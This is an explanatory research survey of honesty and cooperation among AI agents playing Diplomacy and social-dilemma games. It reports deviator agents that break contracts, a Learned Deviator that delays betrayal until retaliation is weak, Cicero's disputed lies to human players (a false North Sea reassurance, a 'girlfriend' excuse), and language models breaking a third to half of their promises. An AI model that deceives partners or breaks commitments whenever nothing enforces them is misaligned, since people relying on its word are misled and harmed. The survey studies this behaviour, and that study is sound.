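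An agent can't score every possible contract because each one pairs two actions from an enormous set. It therefore samples actions for both players and keeps those with the highest weighted sum of the two players' chances of winning. It then calculates the product for every combination of the remaining actions.

The agent also has to estimate what each player would get without the deal, which depends on the deals they could make with others. It starts by assuming that nobody makes a deal. It then simulates bargaining between every pair of players, raises a player's no-deal value if a better alternative appears, and repeats the process. In the example, France would account for the German offer in this way, even though it doesn't directly know about the offer.

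### What agreements are worth

Kramár and colleagues first tested these negotiating agents with binding contracts, comparing them with silent agents that used the same policy and value networks. They varied the number of negotiators in each game from one to six and based each comparison on 10,000 games.

Negotiators won up to 2.49 times as often as silent agents under Propose-Choose, where a contract fixes both players' orders, and up to 1.56 times as often under Mutual Proposal, where a peace contract only prevents the partners from attacking each other. Their advantage grew with the number of negotiators, since each had more potential partners. The larger advantage under Propose-Choose makes sense because its contracts can arrange a supported attack. But the researchers note that a different type of contract might have made Mutual Proposal more effective.

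The ratio of 2.49 overstates how much each negotiator benefited. If it comes from games with six negotiators and one silent agent, and the players' win rates add up to 1, each negotiator won about 15.6 per cent of games and the silent agent 6.3 per cent. Seven equal players would each win 14.3 per cent. Most of the difference therefore comes from the silent agent winning less often, with the gains split among six negotiators, as we would expect in a zero-sum game.

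### Agents that break their contracts

The researchers then made contracts non-binding and introduced agents that could break them. The table lists every type of negotiating agent in the study.

| Agent | Does it keep its contracts? | What does it do if a partner breaks one? |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline Negotiator | Always | Nothing |
| Simple Deviator | Acts as if it had no contract | Nothing |
| Conditional Deviator | Unless breaking them looks better | Nothing |
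| Binary Negotiator | Always | Makes no more contracts with that partner |
| Sanctioning Agent | Always | Tries to lower that partner's chance of winning |
| Learned Deviator | Until a favourable moment, then acts as a Conditional Deviator | Nothing |

A Simple Deviator negotiates like the other agents, then chooses its orders as if the negotiation had not happened. It doesn't plan to exploit its partners, and it sometimes keeps a contract by accident. It still outperformed Baseline Negotiators, because only its partners restricted their actions to follow the contracts.

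A Conditional Deviator plans by simulating the next turn on the assumption that its partner will keep the contract. It then compares the best action it can find with the best action that the contract permits. If the permitted action gives it a 14 per cent chance of winning and a forbidden one gives it 15 per cent, it breaks the contract.

A contract can help a deviator, an agent that breaks its agreements, by revealing what its partner will do. Suppose France and Italy agree that the French army in Marseilles will move to Spain, which is empty, while the Italian army in Piedmont stays where it is. Italy now knows that Marseilles, a French supply centre, will be empty, and can move its army there. Under Propose-Choose, a deviator knows all of its partner's orders in advance.

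Conditional Deviators won two to three times as often as Baseline Negotiators. The Baseline Negotiators were easy to exploit because they behaved as if every contract were binding. A partner could betray them on one turn and get another contract on the next. They resembled a player who always cooperates in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

### Refusing to deal and sanctioning

One of the two defences Kramár and colleagues tested is an agent called a Binary Negotiator. If a player breaks a contract with it, it makes no more contracts with that player for the rest of the game, so both lose the benefit of future agreements with each other.

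A Sanctioning Agent goes further. After a breach, it chooses the action that maximises

*V*₁ − *αV*₂,

where *V*₁ is its own estimated chance of winning, *V*₂ is the deviator's, and *α* is the weight it gives to punishment. If *α* is zero, it doesn't punish at all. As *α* grows, it cares more and more about making the deviator lose, even at the expense of its own chances. The researchers set *α* to 1. If several players have broken contracts with the agent, it subtracts all of their chances.

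For example, suppose a betrayed agent has two options. The first gives the agent a 15 per cent chance of winning and the deviator 20 per cent, while the second gives them 12 and 10 per cent respectively. With *α* at 1, the options score −0.05 and 0.02, so the agent chooses the second. This lowers its own chance of winning by 3 percentage points and the deviator's by 10. The agent would make the same choice with any *α* above 0.3.

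The sanction lasts for the rest of the game, and the deviator can't make amends. In this respect it resembles permanent retaliation in the prisoner's dilemma more than tit-for-tat.

Both defences worked better when more players used them. Binary Negotiators greatly reduced the advantage of Conditional Deviators and sometimes reversed it, but deviators could still win more often when few players were Binary Negotiators. Sanctioning was more effective. When Sanctioning Agents outnumbered the deviators, each deviator won much less often than each Sanctioning Agent.

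The share of defenders matters because only the betrayed player retaliates. When one deviator plays against six Sanctioning Agents, every partner it betrays retaliates. With five deviators and two Sanctioning Agents, most of a deviator's potential victims will never retaliate, and each Sanctioning Agent may have to fight several players at once. When nobody breaks a contract, both types of defender behave exactly like Baseline Negotiators, so they keep all the benefits of negotiation.

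Conditional Deviators were also easy to deter because they considered only the next position on the board. Their value network was trained on games without contracts, so its estimates didn't account for a partner turning hostile. They broke contracts for even the smallest expected gain, often early on, and then faced a hostile partner for the rest of the game.

### A deviator tuned to its opponents

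A more careful deviator might wait until retaliation could no longer hurt it. To test this, the researchers built the Learned Deviator, which keeps all its contracts until two conditions hold on the same turn.

The first condition is that the immediate gain from a breach, *φ*, must be above a threshold. This gain is the agent's chance of winning after its best action minus its chance after its best permitted action.

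The second condition concerns the opponents' remaining strength, *ψ*, which must be below another threshold. To calculate it, the agent looks at the position that would follow the breach and finds the contract partner with the best chance of winning. Then

*ψ* = the smaller of *p* and 1 − *q* − *p*,

where *p* is that partner's chance and *q* is the deviator's own. The expression 1 − *q* − *p* is the combined chance of everyone else.

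| Deviator's chance (*q*) | Strongest partner's chance (*p*) | Everyone else's chance | *ψ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5% | 35% | 5% |
| 45% | 50% | 5% | 5% |
| 30% | 30% | 40% | 30% |

In the top row, the partner is too weak to do much harm. In the middle row, the partner is strong, but the game is nearly a contest between it and the deviator. The partner already has every reason to fight, so breaking the agreement adds little danger. In the bottom row, the partner is strong and still has other rivals to deal with, and provoking it would hurt the deviator.

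When both conditions hold, the agent behaves as a Conditional Deviator for the rest of the game. The researchers tried many pairs of thresholds, playing over 40,000 games with each pair, and kept the pair that did best against six Sanctioning Agents. Results were very similar under the two protocols.

| Result for the best thresholds | Mutual Proposal | Propose-Choose |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
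| Advantage in win rate over Sanctioning Agents | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| Average turn of the breach | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a breach, in turns | 101 | 110 |
| Games won after a breach | 53.1% | 52.6% |

The advantage is a ratio of win rates, so if the seven win rates add up to 1, an advantage of 1.7 per cent means that the deviator won about 14.5 per cent of games and each Sanctioning Agent about 14.3 per cent. Against opponents that never retaliated, Conditional Deviators had won two to three times as often.

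The share of contracts kept can make an agent look more trustworthy than it is, because an agent can make a contract on almost every turn and needs to break only one at the right moment. If an agent made one contract per turn in games of 100 turns and broke one contract in every fifth game, it would still keep 99.8 per cent of them. The 53 per cent win rate also doesn't show how much a betrayal helps the agent win. The agent waits to betray until the potential gain is large and the risk is small, so it may often have been winning already.

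According to Kramár and colleagues, human players sometimes keep their promises until one crucial breach late in the game, as the Learned Deviator does. They cite Niculae, Kumar and colleagues (2015), who looked for signs of coming betrayal in the messages of Diplomacy players who had long been allies (*Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal*). The similarity probably comes from the game itself, because a player betrayed late has fewer turns in which to retaliate and may have too few units to do so effectively.

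### What the agents learned and what was built in

The agents learned very little of this behaviour. Anthony and colleagues had trained the policy and value networks, first to imitate people and then by reinforcement learning in games without messages. Kramár and colleagues froze these networks, so the agents did not change how they evaluated positions or generated orders once they could negotiate. The same team also wrote the protocols, the procedure for choosing contracts and the rules for breaking them.

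The researchers also programmed the sanctions. The agents did not discover that punishing a breach would make others more honest, nor did they choose the weight of 1. The only behaviour the researchers optimised against opponents was the timing of the Learned Deviator's breach, which depends on two thresholds. They had already decided that the agent should consider its immediate gain and its opponents' strength, but the search could have selected thresholds that led to early or frequent betrayal. It is therefore a real finding that the breaches were late and rare.

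The experiment therefore shows that honesty is advantageous when other agents sanction dishonesty, but not that learning agents will become honest. Similarly, the learners in the earlier prisoner's dilemma and Gifting experiments cooperated with partners that already reciprocated but had trouble cooperating with each other.

The behavior of Sanctioning Agents is also closer to reciprocity than to a norm. Each agent responds only to breaches of its own contracts. If Italy betrays France, Germany goes on dealing with Italy as before, even if Germany saw what happened. By the test described at the start of the report, there would be evidence of a norm only if bystanders like Germany punished the betrayal too.

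Later work left more of the negotiation to learning. In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) trained agents to decide what to propose, whether to commit to the joint plan and how to act if another agent refuses. Each agent maximises its own reward, instead of the product of gains that Kramár and colleagues used. The researchers proved that mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma under these rules, and their agents earned more than several other kinds of learner in a range of social dilemmas. But if every agent commits, the environment carries out the plan, so the agents have no chance to break their agreement.

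### Why the sanctioning population is only near equilibrium

A population of Sanctioning Agents isn't quite in equilibrium, because an agent that switched to being a Learned Deviator would win 1.0 to 1.7 per cent more often.

An agent might also gain by keeping its contracts but no longer sanctioning those who break theirs. In the earlier example, sanctioning lowered the agent's own chance of winning from 15 to 12 per cent, so an agent that cared only about winning would let the betrayal go unsanctioned. Kramár and colleagues examined the incentives both to deviate and to stop sanctioning, and called the population "near-equilibrium".

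This small instability could grow if all the agents kept learning. As more of them broke contracts, sanctioning would put agents at a greater disadvantage, because each would have more opponents to punish. Some might then stop sanctioning, which would let agents gain more by breaking contracts. The researchers didn't train a whole population over time, so we don't know how far this process would go.

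By contrast, simple repeated games can have a fully stable cooperative equilibrium. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, for example, two patient players can sustain cooperation if each threatens to defect forever once the other defects. After one player defects, the other's best reply is to defect too, so carrying out the threat requires no sacrifice. In Diplomacy, the best reply to a betrayal may be to make peace with the betrayer and focus on another opponent. A betrayed player may also be too weak to retaliate, whereas a player in the prisoner's dilemma can impose the same punishment in every round.

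Kramár and colleagues suggest having the same agents play many games of Diplomacy together. A player that betrayed an ally late in one game could then lose its allies in the next, and a player that punished the betrayal could make up its losses later through more honest treatment. In *AI for the board game Diplomacy*, Bachrach and Kramár (2022) also propose trust and reputation systems, which could extend these consequences to games against new opponents. The researchers didn't test either idea in Diplomacy.

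### Promises, repetition and enforcement among language models

In experiments, language models often break promises when nothing enforces them, though most of the evidence comes from games much simpler than Diplomacy. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in games played only once and found that they departed from their publicly announced actions in 56.6 per cent of scenarios. The researchers assigned the announcements, so the models were breaking promises they hadn't chosen to make. In Diplomacy with free negotiation, a preliminary analysis in *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) found that models broke between 35.2 and 51.2 per cent of their promises on average.

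Repeated play made only some models more honest. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, had groups of five agents play six games for ten rounds each. In each round, an agent wrote a private plan, announced an action to the group and then chose what to do. All the agents saw the results and rated their trust in one another before the next round. When all five agents were copies of the same model, they broke between zero (Claude Opus 4.6 in one game) and 98.6 per cent (Llama 4 Maverick in another) of their announcements.

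One of the games was the Diner's Dilemma, in which a group splits a restaurant bill equally, so each diner is tempted to order an expensive meal. All copies of Claude Opus 4.6 broke their announcements in the first round, but only 6 per cent did in the second, and the rate then stayed between 12 and 28 per cent. Copies of GPT-5.2 broke at least 90 per cent of their announcements in every round. Having the same partners and a record of their behaviour was therefore not enough to make every model do what it had announced.

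In the same game, a count of broken promises can mislead. Llama 4 Maverick broke 98.4 per cent of its announcements, but usually by announcing an expensive meal and ordering a cheap one. Its copies earned 2.99 each on average, close to the 3 they would get if everyone always ordered cheaply. The GPT-5.2 copies ordered expensive meals and earned 2 each. Both models were unreliable, but only GPT-5.2 broke its word in ways that hurt the group. Broken contracts in the Diplomacy experiments are less ambiguous, because both partners agreed to the contracts and expected to benefit from them.

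Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared repetition and reputation with enforced contracts in *CoopEval*. They paired six models in every combination across four social dilemmas. All the models defected in a single round with no added mechanism. The researchers then added one of four mechanisms that can each, in theory, support cooperation among selfish players: repeated play with the same partner, new partners whose past behaviour was visible, a mediator that could act for the players, or contracts that changed their payoffs.

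In practice, contracts and mediation worked best. Repetition also produced cooperation, but it fell sharply when partners varied. In that study's prisoner's dilemma, for example, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. If the players agree that a lone defector must pay the cooperator 1.5, defecting against a cooperator earns 1.5 instead of 3, which is less than the 2 for cooperating. Cooperating against a defector also earns 1.5, which is more than the 1 for defecting. Each player therefore does best to cooperate whatever the other does, as long as somebody enforces the payment.

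Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, measured the difference enforcement makes when models negotiate their own terms. Two copies of a model cross a board of red and blue squares. Each starts with chips of mainly one colour and may need the other's chips to reach the goal, so they promise to supply chips for some of each other's moves. Without enforcement, six models released in 2025 failed to keep these promises 32 per cent of the time on average, ranging from 1 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94 per cent for a small Qwen model. Some of these failures may have been mistakes, because a player could promise a chip and then spend it.

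The researchers then let the players negotiate a contract before the game, and a program enforced it. The players' combined score rose from 77 to 89 per cent of the maximum. On boards where neither player could finish alone, both reached the goal in 79 per cent of games, compared with 61 per cent without a contract.

Enforcement alone didn't guarantee this improvement. In another version, the contract remained in ordinary language, and a separate language model decided whether it covered each move. On the same boards, both players finished in only 46 per cent of games. The contracts covered about as many squares as before, an average of roughly 1.3 per player, but each player needed two chips from the other. Players therefore usually had to make further trades, and those with ordinary-language contracts made fewer of them. When they refused a trade, they nearly always cited the existing contract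 as the reason.

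## How honest and cooperative are language-model players of Diplomacy?

The contracts that Kramár and colleagues tested specified which orders a player could give, so a program could check whether the player had kept them. In full-press Diplomacy, players write whatever they like, including vague assurances, conditional offers and remarks unrelated to the game. This makes honesty harder to build into an agent and to measure. The best-known attempt to build an honest agent is Cicero, which Meta introduced in 2022 and which generates its messages from the moves it plans to make.

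### From planned moves to messages

In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues describe Cicero, a system in which a planning program chooses the moves and a language model with 2.7 billion parameters writes the messages. The language model learned from 12.9 million messages that people exchanged in about 40,000 webDiplomacy games. Imitating those messages alone would not have tied its words to Cicero's moves, so the designers gave it an "intent" for each message, a set of planned actions for Cicero and the player it is writing to. For example, if the intent is for Cicero to enter Bulgaria with the other player's support, the model might write a request for that support.

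To train the model this way, the researchers needed an intent for every human message in the data. They trained a second model to predict orders from conversations, because the orders a player went on to give might not match a message if the player had lied or changed plans after a later message. They trained it only on turns in which a lie detector found no sign that the player was lying about their orders. To label a message, they gave this second model the conversation up to that point, followed by an invented reply that signalled agreement, and used its prediction as the intent. In a small test, 97 per cent of these labels matched the message's content, compared with 77 per cent for a simpler method.

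During each negotiation period, Cicero works as follows:

1. It predicts what every player will do, based on the board and its conversations so far. It uses piKL for this, with a model of human play that takes the messages into account.
2. It chooses its own best action against those predictions.
3. It combines this action with one for the recipient. It considers actions that the recipient is likely to take and picks the one that is best for Cicero.
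4. The language model writes a message that fits this pair of actions, and several filters check it.
5. Cicero repeats the process whenever it sends or receives a message. When time runs out, it plays its latest plan.

The second step determines how far Cicero's own words bind it. Cicero chooses the action *a* that maximises

*u*(*a*) + *λ* log *τ*(*a*).

Here, *u*(*a*) is the action's expected value, *τ*(*a*) is the probability that a person would choose it after the same conversation, and *λ* is 0.003. Suppose Cicero has promised a move, and the model of human play gives that move a probability of 90 per cent and a treacherous one 5 per cent. The formula then favours the promised move by 0.003 × log(0.90/0.05), or about 0.009. If we measure value as a share of the total score, Cicero breaks the promise whenever doing so raises its expected share by more than about 0.9 percentage points.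 Bakhtin and colleagues used a larger *λ* to predict the other players, so conversations affect Cicero's predictions of their moves more than its choice of its own.

Cicero predicts what a person would probably do after a given conversation and checks whether that player would gain by doing something else. It doesn't try to label messages as true or false. In one test position, Cicero played France and offered England a truce. When England accepted, Cicero estimated an 85 per cent chance that England would retreat and withdrew its own fleet. When England replied that it couldn't trust France, Cicero predicted an attack and attacked first. When England demanded that France also move its armies out of Kiel and Holland, Cicero withdrew the fleet but kept the armies where they could defend.

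The language model could still contradict the plan. Experts read its unfiltered messages in 126 positions and found 93 per cent of them consistent with Cicero's planned moves, compared with 76 per cent for a version that was given neither the plan nor the board. One filter therefore removed messages that made the planned moves seem less likely. In a test, it caught 65 per cent of the messages it should have removed. Sixteen other classifiers caught 83 per cent of nonsensical messages.

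Another filter estimated how each message would affect the other players' moves and discarded messages that would make Cicero's own plan less valuable. It was meant to stop Cicero from warning a player about an attack. The design therefore aimed for messages that were true but selective.

Cicero played 40 games against 82 people in an anonymous online league. The researchers did not tell these people that a program was taking part. Cicero averaged 25.8 per cent of the score, compared with 12.4 per cent for its opponents, and finished in the top 10 per cent of those who played more than one game.

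### The dispute over deception

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they controlled Cicero's dialogue to be "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Answering questions on Reddit in December 2022, the team wrote through its account, MetaAI_Official, that Cicero sometimes changes its planned moves but "does not intentionally lie".

Park, Goldstein and colleagues disputed this in *AI Deception* (2023; published in *Patterns* in 2024) after reading transcripts of Cicero's games. In their main example, Cicero, playing France, planned with Germany to invade the North Sea, then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues argue that a change of mind can't explain this, because Cicero had planned the betrayal before it reassured England.

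They also describe agreements that Cicero broke. It agreed with England to keep an area free of military units, but soon proposed to Germany that they attack England. In another game, playing as Austria, it broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia. When the Russian player asked why, Cicero said it had expected Russia to betray it. After a technical fault took Cicero offline for ten minutes, it claimed it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

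Cicero's designers and Park and colleagues judge honesty differently. The designers consider a message honest if it matches Cicero's plan when it is sent. Park and colleagues define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth, whether or not there is an intention to deceive. Under that definition, an agent whose promises all matched its current plans could still be deceptive if it regularly abandoned those plans to its partners' disadvantage.

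The LessWrong post *We need to talk about Cicero* considers the most favourable reading of the North Sea case, which is that Cicero changed its plan between one message and the next and each message was true when sent. The post calls this reading technically possible but absurd, because a plan that lasts for one message is hardly an intention. It also notes that people who change their minds in good faith usually tell those relying on them, which Cicero didn't do with England.

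Cicero's design suggests several possible explanations for the message to England. An intent is a list of moves, which can't easily express a promise to help *if* somebody invades. For later turns, the moves in an intent came from a model that imitates people, not from Cicero's planner, so promises about the future were even less tied to what Cicero planned to do. Bakhtin and colleagues also acknowledge that hostile plans gave the language model unfamiliar inputs, because people rarely reveal such plans to their victims. Any of these could produce a false reassurance that misled England, even without a separate plan to deceive.

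The remark about a girlfriend is simpler to explain, because intents cover only moves. Nothing in the design required Cicero's statements about other subjects to be true, and people make such excuses. Park and colleagues suggest that the lie may have helped Cicero by making it seem human.

Meta responded to this criticism by telling the *New York Post* that its models "are trained solely to play the game Diplomacy", according to Prophecy Update (2024), a blog that reposted the news. This is a reasonable point about the danger outside the game, since Diplomacy's rules allow lying, but it doesn't answer the objection that the published description of Cicero was wrong.

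Park and colleagues' argument that Cicero misled its allies is stronger than the argument that it didn't. However, they chose striking examples from the transcripts, so their evidence doesn't show whether Cicero misled allies more or less often than the people it played against.

### Broken commitments and suspected lies

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) made that comparison in 24 new games. Each game had two to four human players, recruited from Diplomacy forums, and copies of Cicero played the remaining powers. The humans knew they would face a program but not which powers it controlled. They marked each message they sent as true, false or neutral, and each one they received as true or false.

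Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. It held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 games if all the players had been equally good. The average supply centre counts at the end of the games are further evidence that Cicero played better. As Austria, for example, Cicero averaged 7.9 centres and people averaged 1.0, though the two were almost level as Italy.

To find broken promises, the researchers trained a program to translate messages into a formal description of the moves they mention. The program counts a broken commitment when a player commits to a move, or agrees to one that somebody else suggests, but leaves it out of their final orders.

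| Sender and recipient | Messages | Detected broken commitments | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero to people | 6,960 | 53 | 0.76% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 77 | 0.58% |
| People to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% |
| People to people | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% |

By this measure, Cicero broke its word less often than people did. But the shares depend on how much each side wrote, and Cicero wrote about twice as many messages per seat. The counts per seat were almost equal, with the program detecting about 1.3 broken commitments for each Cicero and 1.4 for each person.

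The detector also made many mistakes. In a sample of about 4,800 messages, only about half of the broken commitments it reported were real (precision 0.51), and it missed 29 per cent of the real ones (recall 0.71). If its precision and recall were the same for Cicero and for people, the true shares would be about 0.7 times those in the table, and Cicero would still have the lower rate. But Cicero and people write differently, and a moderate difference between their false alarm rates could remove the gap.

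The detector misses some kinds of deception because it recognises only commitments to particular moves and looks back only one message. In one game, a person playing Italy deceived Cicero, which was playing Turkey, after agreeing to an alliance. The detector missed this because an alliance isn't a move. It might also have missed Cicero's conditional promise to England.

People nevertheless suspected Cicero more than they suspected each other, marking 14.4 per cent of its messages as lies but only 7.1 per cent of those from other people. These suspicions are poor evidence of lying. Recipients marked 162 messages between people as lies, but the senders had marked only five of those as lies. Players knew that a program was present and became better at recognising it as the game went on, so they may have distrusted Cicero because it was a program, or because its messages sounded odd.

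People also lied more to Cicero than to each other. They marked 273 of their messages to Cicero as lies (about 5.3 per cent), compared with 45 of their messages to each other (about 2.0 per cent). Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that people expected Cicero not to hold grudges. Cicero's designers had acknowledged that it didn't model how its messages would affect its relationships with other players over the rest of the game. If people noticed this, they had the same reason to exploit Cicero as deviators had to exploit the Baseline Negotiators, which never retaliated.

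Cicero was also less persuasive than human players. Wongkamjan and colleagues counted a suggestion as persuasive if the recipient adopted a move they hadn't originally planned. People persuaded other people with 21.1 per cent of their suggestions, while Cicero persuaded people with 10.9 per cent of its own. Jonathan May, one of the researchers, said in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) that Cicero "struggles to be really convincing or duplicitous" and owes its success to knowing which moves to make.

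A separate experiment makes it doubtful that deception won Cicero many games. In 180 games between seven copies of Cicero, three copies could send messages and four could not. The researchers compared ordinary messages, messages restricted to game actions, and random messages taken from old games. The best kind of message gained a copy only about 0.2 more supply centres than random messages did, and the margin of error included zero. Playing France instead of Russia gained a copy 2.8 centres. Messages might matter more against people than against other copies, however.

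### Promises by general-purpose models

Cicero's language model learned from Diplomacy games. *Democratizing Diplomacy*, a 2026 AAAI conference paper, tested general-purpose models with no such training. The researchers gave each model a written description of the board, its relations with the other powers and the legal moves for its units. The results therefore show how existing models respond to a prompt, not what they would learn by playing.

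To estimate how often models keep their promises, the researchers tracked four models, each playing France in eight games. One copy of GPT-4o identified promises in France's messages and sorted them into four types: defence (such as a non-aggression pact), neutrality (staying out of a conflict), offence (a joint attack) and support for another unit. If it found several possible promises, the researchers kept only the one identified with the most confidence. A second copy of GPT-4o compared the promise with France's next orders. It counted a promise as broken if France directly violated it, helped someone else violate it or failed to carry it out.

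Gemini-2.5-Flash had the lowest betrayal rate, at 35 per cent, and Kimi-K2 the highest, at 51 per cent. The rates also varied greatly by type of promise.

| Model | Defence | Neutrality | Offence | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 18.9% | 10.4% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3 | 34.1% | 25.3% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| Mistral-Small | 28.7% | 23.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
| Kimi-K2 | 49.3% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

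All four models broke most of their promises to attack together or give support. Gemini-2.5-Flash and Kimi-K2 differed mainly in how often they kept promises to leave others alone. We can't compare these percentages with Cicero's 0.76 per cent because that figure is a share of all messages, not of promises.

The researchers interpret the pattern as strategic, with models keeping promises that are easy to keep and breaking those that would limit their freedom. The paper's appendix suggests that lack of skill may also explain it. The models rarely used support orders and often got them wrong when they did. Their prompt listed possible supports for their own units, but they had to work out how to support another player's units themselves. A model could therefore try to help an ally and fail, whereas it can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing.

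The models might also have broken promises by accident. When they wrote their orders, they saw only their own summary of the negotiations, which could leave a promise out. The prompt for this summary included questions about which moves they had agreed to and whether they intended to carry them out. The question about their intentions reminded them that they could break their word.

The judges are another source of uncertainty. The researchers ran GPT-4o on 50 messages at three randomness settings, and the three versions gave the same answer 84 per cent of the time. Corrected for chance, the agreement was moderate (a Cohen's kappa of 0.5). This shows only how consistent GPT-4o is with itself, and an experienced player might disagree with it about which orders are betrayals. The researchers also told the judge to treat phrases such as "Let's…" as possible promises, so some of the broken promises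 may have been only suggestions.

The researchers found no clear relationship between a model's size and its betrayal rate. With four models and eight games each, they could have detected only a very strong relationship.

The standard prompt told models to pursue "world domination" and expand aggressively, which probably lowered cooperation. *Democratizing Diplomacy* reports that a more aggressive prompt cut the share of Mistral-Small's orders telling units to stay where they were from 58.9 to 24.1 per cent, without any training. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) similarly notes that prompts can turn a model's negotiating style from cooperative to adversarial. A betrayal rate therefore describes a model's behaviour under particular instructions.

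How honest and cooperative a model is also depends on its opponent. In one game, Kimi-K2 played France and threatened Italy, a weaker model, until Italy gave in to its demands, then invaded anyway. In another, Kimi-K2 played Turkey and gave up Constantinople to OpenAI's o3, although it could have defended the city. When o3 went on to eliminate it, Kimi-K2 thanked o3 and passed on information about Italy. These are single games, but a model that is reliable only towards strong neighbours isn't following a norm of keeping promises.

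Friendly relations may still restrain some models. Other players rated o3 unusually favourably for a player of its military strength. The researchers suspected that it was reluctant to attack its friends, so they had o3 and Kimi-K2 play without messages. In those games, o3 outscored Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points. With messages, the difference was 0.65 points and not statistically significant. This fits their explanation, but o3 might have gained less from negotiation than Kimi-K2 for some other reason.

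### What changed during training

In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-235B-A22B, an open model with 235 billion parameters, trained by playing full-press Diplomacy. The training used group relative policy optimisation, the method that led to greedy play in the experiments of Piche and colleagues. They analysed two runs of 25 training steps, with 128 games per step. The model's performance improved in only one of them.

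The model gained or lost 1 point for each supply centre it won or lost, with a bonus of 0.2 for each centre above its starting number. It also earned 0.02 for each message it sent in a movement phase, so 50 messages earned as much as winning one centre, before the bonus. It lost points for messages in other phases and for badly formed commands. The reward did not depend on whether its messages were true or whether it kept its promises.

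Yan and colleagues divided each step's games into eight groups of 16 and compared results within each group, where the other agents had the same random seed. This reduces the effect of luck, but those agents could still respond differently from game to game because they could receive different messages. The researchers don't name the model that controlled the other agents.

The two runs began to diverge when the successful one learned to use the command that ends a phase of the game and the other didn't. Their rewards separated three steps later. Because using this command has nothing to do with diplomacy, a rising reward in such a game doesn't prove that a model is negotiating better.

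To find out how the model's language changed, Yan and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which break down a language model's internal activity into many features that often respond to a recognisable kind of text. They fed the records of the successful training run into another model, Gemma 3, and looked for features that became more active as training progressed. Some responded to formal treaty language, such as proposals for non-aggression pacts, and others responded to explicit offers to trade concessions.

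The researchers then tested whether such descriptions helped people tell early text from late text. Participants saw two short excerpts and picked the later one, first without help and then with a hint about what had supposedly increased. Without a hint, they chose correctly about 48 per cent of the time.

| Hint: what increased during training | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
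| Claims to territory and spheres of influence | +52 |
| Ultimatums | +32 |
| Coalitions against a common enemy | +27 |
| Offers of explicit exchange | −2 |
| Formal non-aggression pacts | −15 |
| Peace proposals that hide an attack | −23 |

The hints about exchange and treaties didn't help participants, but some excerpts may not have contained such language, so this doesn't show that it became rarer. The only evidence that the model learned to talk more about reciprocity comes from the features. The clearer changes were towards territorial claims, ultimatums and writing like Napoleon. All of these results are uncertain, since 32 people gave only 277 answers across 18 hints.

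The most worrying hypothesis was that the model increasingly proposed pacts with powers it secretly planned to attack. Giving this hypothesis as a hint to judges that were language models rather than people raised their accuracy on the excerpts by 26.7 percentage points, but the p-value was 0.653, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The study therefore provides no good evidence that training taught the model to hide attacks behind pacts, but it doesn't rule it out. Each excerpt was only 250 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), often too short to include both a promise and the orders that break it.

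None of these tests measured whether the model kept its promises. The researchers could have applied the promise judges from *Democratizing Diplomacy* to games from the start and end of the run. Proposing more pacts could just mean that the model talked more, but if it also kept a larger share of them, that would be evidence that it had become more reliable.

The reward encouraged the model to send more messages, and late in the successful run it began to send the same message repeatedly. It also began to write duplicate entries in its private diary, although it received no reward for these. Yan and colleagues interpret the duplicate entries as a habit that spread from a rewarded action to a similar unrewarded one. A measure of cooperation based on the number of friendly messages would have counted the repeated messages as an increase in cooperation.

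A prompt can also produce some of the behaviour that the features picked out. Yan and colleagues gave an untrained Qwen3 model a description of ten behaviours, with examples from the training run. Its score averaged 43.7 over ten games, compared with 38.2 without the description. They report a t-statistic of 2.9 and a p-value of 0.006, but if the published margins are standard deviations, the t-statistic should be about 2.1, which makes the gain less certain. The ten behaviours included reciprocal exchange and formal pacts, but also ultimatums and reflections on how to manipulate others, so we can't tell whether the cooperative ones helped.

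## Which changes to training make learners cooperate?

The Qwen model that learned Diplomacy by playing it earned points for supply centres and messages, but not for keeping its promises. Researchers have tried changing this kind of training by rewarding agents for the other players' results, making the learning rule account for how partners learn, or giving agents a wider variety of partners. All of these changes can produce cooperation in simple games, but how the trained agents respond when a partner defects is a harder test.

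### Summed rewards

The simplest change is to give every agent the sum of all the players' rewards. In the prisoner's dilemma, the sum is 6 if both players cooperate, 5 if only one does and 2 if neither does. Cooperating therefore earns 6 instead of 5 against a cooperator, and 5 instead of 2 against a defector, so the agent learns to cooperate whatever its partner does. The sum weights the partner's payoff as heavily as the agent's own, so *w* is 1 in the earlier calculation of prosocial preferences, above both thresholds.

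Piche and colleagues trained language models this way in Trust-and-Split, the game in which players talk and then divide ten coins. Two such models earned 49.9 each per round, almost the maximum of 50. But when one played a model trained only on its own reward, it earned 17.5 and the other model earned 50.6. It would have done better by being greedy too, since two greedy models earn 27.5 each.

In *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues found the same weakness in small neural networks that divided items between them. Agents trained on summed rewards didn't learn to retaliate after a partner defected. Training them with defectors might not help, because retaliation usually lowers the sum.

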